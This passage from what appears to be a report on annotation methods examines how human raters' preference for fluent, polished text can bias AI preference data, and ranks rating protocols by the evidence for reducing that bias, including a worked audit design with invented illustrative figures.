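Single scores also have drawbacks. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback methods, notes that they may fail to distinguish answers of similar quality. A small bias is most likely to decide the result in those cases. Scores are also unstable. Elangovan and colleagues cite research on recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed a rating when they rated the same item again soon afterwards. Some studies have found comparisons more consistent than ratings. For developers who keep using pairs, Elangovan and colleagues advise shuffling the order so that the same model's answer does not always come first.

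### When raters do not know

Most rating tasks require a verdict even when the rater doesn't know enough to give one. In the third experiment by Brashier and colleagues, participants had to rate the truth of every statement. A later quiz let them say they did not know the answer, and they did so for 48% of the questions and answered only 8% incorrectly. False statements about facts they did not know had received an average truth rating of 3.98, above the scale's midpoint of 3.5, so participants had leaned toward "true" on claims they could not judge.

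A "cannot judge" option would keep such guesses out of the data. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changed the distribution of answers. However, raters could use the option to avoid hard work, and if the developer dropped the pairs they skipped, the training data would contain fewer difficult questions. It would be better to send those pairs to raters who know the subject or have sources to consult.

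Sources should help most with claims a rater knows nothing about, because accuracy instructions do little for those. But even trustworthy information may not remove the effect of how easy a claim is to process. Brashier and colleagues cite an experiment in which the truth effect persisted even when participants had advice from someone they knew to be 100% accurate. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) also list reliable advice among the measures that have failed to eliminate it. Reading a source and comparing it with the claim may work better than relying on advice, but these experiments did not test that.

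Developers can also show raters a model-written critique that points out possible flaws. In a 2022 study by William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI, raters found about 50% more flaws in summaries with such critiques. The study did not test whether smooth prose had hidden those flaws. A critique can itself be fluent and wrong, so developers should include some with known mistakes to see whether raters accept them.

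### Removing inconsistent raters

Another approach is to collect labels as usual and then remove the least reliable raters. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many ratings do not reflect a real preference, and propose finding such ratings by asking people to rate the same thing more than once.

Researchers studied two datasets in which people gave scores on 100-point scales. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. The researchers looked for pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person, and called the ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 19.9% of the pairs were inconsistent, compared with 35.7% in PluriHarms. An appendix gives 54.9% for a much larger set of PRISM pairs, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs are included.

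The clearest examples are 44 cases in PRISM in which a person gave different scores to the same reply from the same model. One person scored a friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of these cases and had formed one on the spot in 14.

To study filtering, Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency another way. They divided the variance of a person's harm ratings within one theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected for random sets of that person's ratings. A higher ratio meant less consistency. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half.

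The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves, although the paper's abstract presents them as the shift that filtering causes. If each half supplied the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

The abstract also says that filtering changes the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This figure comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters and took their majority vote. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters, rather than from all of them, changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The 17 changes are about 11% of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms. The published 18.6% seems to combine both counts.

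These changes do not show that filtering improved the verdicts, because there was no independent standard of harm. The measure may even penalize careful raters, since requests about privacy can range from trivial to serious, and a rater who distinguishes between them will give more varied ratings than one who calls them all harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

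Developers can't easily screen for these raters in advance either, since demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. Calio, Nadarevic and Musch (2025) report in *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability* that the usual measures of susceptibility to the truth effect are also too unreliable for comparing individuals.

### Why consistency checks miss a steady bias

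A rater who always chooses the smoother answer will pass any test based on repeated items, because they will make the same choice every time. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation, which is that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look reliable even if the developer meant something else.

Filtering out raters who answer inconsistently can make the bias worse. Suppose half of the raters always choose the smoother answer, and the other half choose the more accurate one 90% of the time. When the smoother answer is less accurate, it gets 55% of the votes. If the raters see the same pairs again, those who favour smoothness repeat their choice every time, while those who favour accuracy do so only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A developer who required 90% consistency would remove all the raters who favour accuracy, and the smoother answer would then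 get every vote.

Rewording an item reveals more than repeating it, provided that researchers look at the direction of the changes. Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of three pairs of requests that they judged to have the same meaning:

| Request | Ratings more than 30 points apart | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override a reactor's safety systems | 24.2% | 79.6 | 64.7 |
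| Reverse-engineer an app | 22.2% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| A request about Goldman Sachs | 5.0% | 6.2 | 6.2 |

The wording changed many people's ratings of both the reactor and app requests. The changes almost cancelled out for the app but mostly went the same way for the reactor, so a reward model trained on ratings like the reactor's would learn the difference. The reactor wordings may not be exactly equivalent, though, because only one mentions ignoring alarms.

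Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating some items adds 5–10% to the cost of a rating project, and that adding reworded items brings the total to 15–25%. A full study, with interviews and comparisons between groups of raters, adds 50% or more.

### An audit with plain and polished claims

A developer can test whether raters are biased toward fluent text by having them rate true and false claims, each written in a plain and a polished version. Independent readers should confirm that the two versions of each claim mean the same thing and sound equally certain, and their reading times should show that the polished version is easier to read.

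Each rater should see only one version of a claim, because reading it twice could make it seem truer. For each claim, half of the raters see the plain version and half see the polished one. All raters should see the same mix of claims. Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani (2026) found in *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect* that people believe unfamiliar statements more when the surrounding statements are obviously true than when they are obviously false.

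Suppose the audit produces these results, which are invented:

| | Plain wording | Polished wording |
|---|---|---|
| False claims accepted | 30% | 40% |
| True claims accepted | 70% | 80% |
| Correct judgments overall | 70% | 70% |

Polished wording makes raters 10 percentage points more likely to accept a claim, whether the claim is true or false. The share of correct judgments therefore stays at 70%, and a developer who checked only overall accuracy would miss the bias. If polish raised acceptance of true claims and lowered acceptance of false ones, it would be helping raters judge.

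With 400 independent judgments of false claims in each wording, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.3 × 0.7/400 + 0.4 × 0.6/400) = 0.0335

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times this, or about 6.6 points, so the true difference probably lies between 3.4 and 16.6 points.

The margin is wider if the judgments are not independent. Suppose a separate group of 20 raters judged each wording, with 20 judgments per rater and a correlation of 0.05 between judgments by the same rater. The variance would be 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as large, widening the margin to about 9.2 points. This problem is smaller if every rater judges both plain and polished claims, because a trusting rater then affects both averages. Reusing a small number of claims also widens the margin, since some claims may respond to polishing more than others. The analysis should account for differences among raters and among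 claims.

The developer can use the same audit to test a new protocol by randomly assigning some raters to the usual task and others to the new one, then comparing the effect of polish in the two groups. This takes far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in that effect from 10 points to 5, the developer would need about 2,800 independent judgments of false claims for each wording under each protocol, or about 11,200 in total. At 50 cents each, the price Ghafouri and colleagues use in their example, these would cost about $5,600. Including true claims would roughly double that.

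The audit measures whether raters believe claims, not which answers they prefer. To test preference, the developer could pair an accurate answer in plain wording with an inaccurate one in polished wording, then show other raters the same pair with the styles swapped. The difference between the two groups' choices would show how much polished wording can offset an error.

### Ranking the protocols

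This section ranks protocol changes, starting with those that have the best evidence that they make raters rely less on how easy a text is to process or pay more attention to errors. None of this evidence comes from preference pairs used to measure a bias toward fluent text, so applying it to preference training is always an inference.

| Rank | Change | Evidence from ratings of model answers | Evidence from psychology or surveys |
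|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check facts before scoring | Scores followed errors more closely, but these raters also looked facts up | Reduced the effect of repetition, mainly for known facts |
| 2 | Warn raters about ease | None | Reduced the effects of repetition and rhyme |
| 3 | Provide critiques or sources | Critiques helped raters find flaws; no test of sources | Reliable advice did not eliminate the truth effect |
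| 4 | Split answers into claims | No test of the effect on fluency bias | Single claims still produce the truth effect |
| 5 | Use separate raters for truth and style | One fault affected ratings of other qualities, but no test of the remedy | None |
| 6 | Offer "cannot judge" | None | Changed the distribution of survey answers |
| 7 | Rate answers singly | No test of the effect on fluency bias | Relative fluency failed to replicate |
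| 8 | Allow more time | None | Extra thought helped only when people could check the claim |

Fact-checking ranks above warnings because it has some support from ratings of model answers, although the laboratory evidence for warnings is about as strong. A developer can easily use both, and warnings may be more useful for poems and stories. The ranking omits removing inconsistent raters because that addresses unstable judgments, and a preference for fluent text can be stable.
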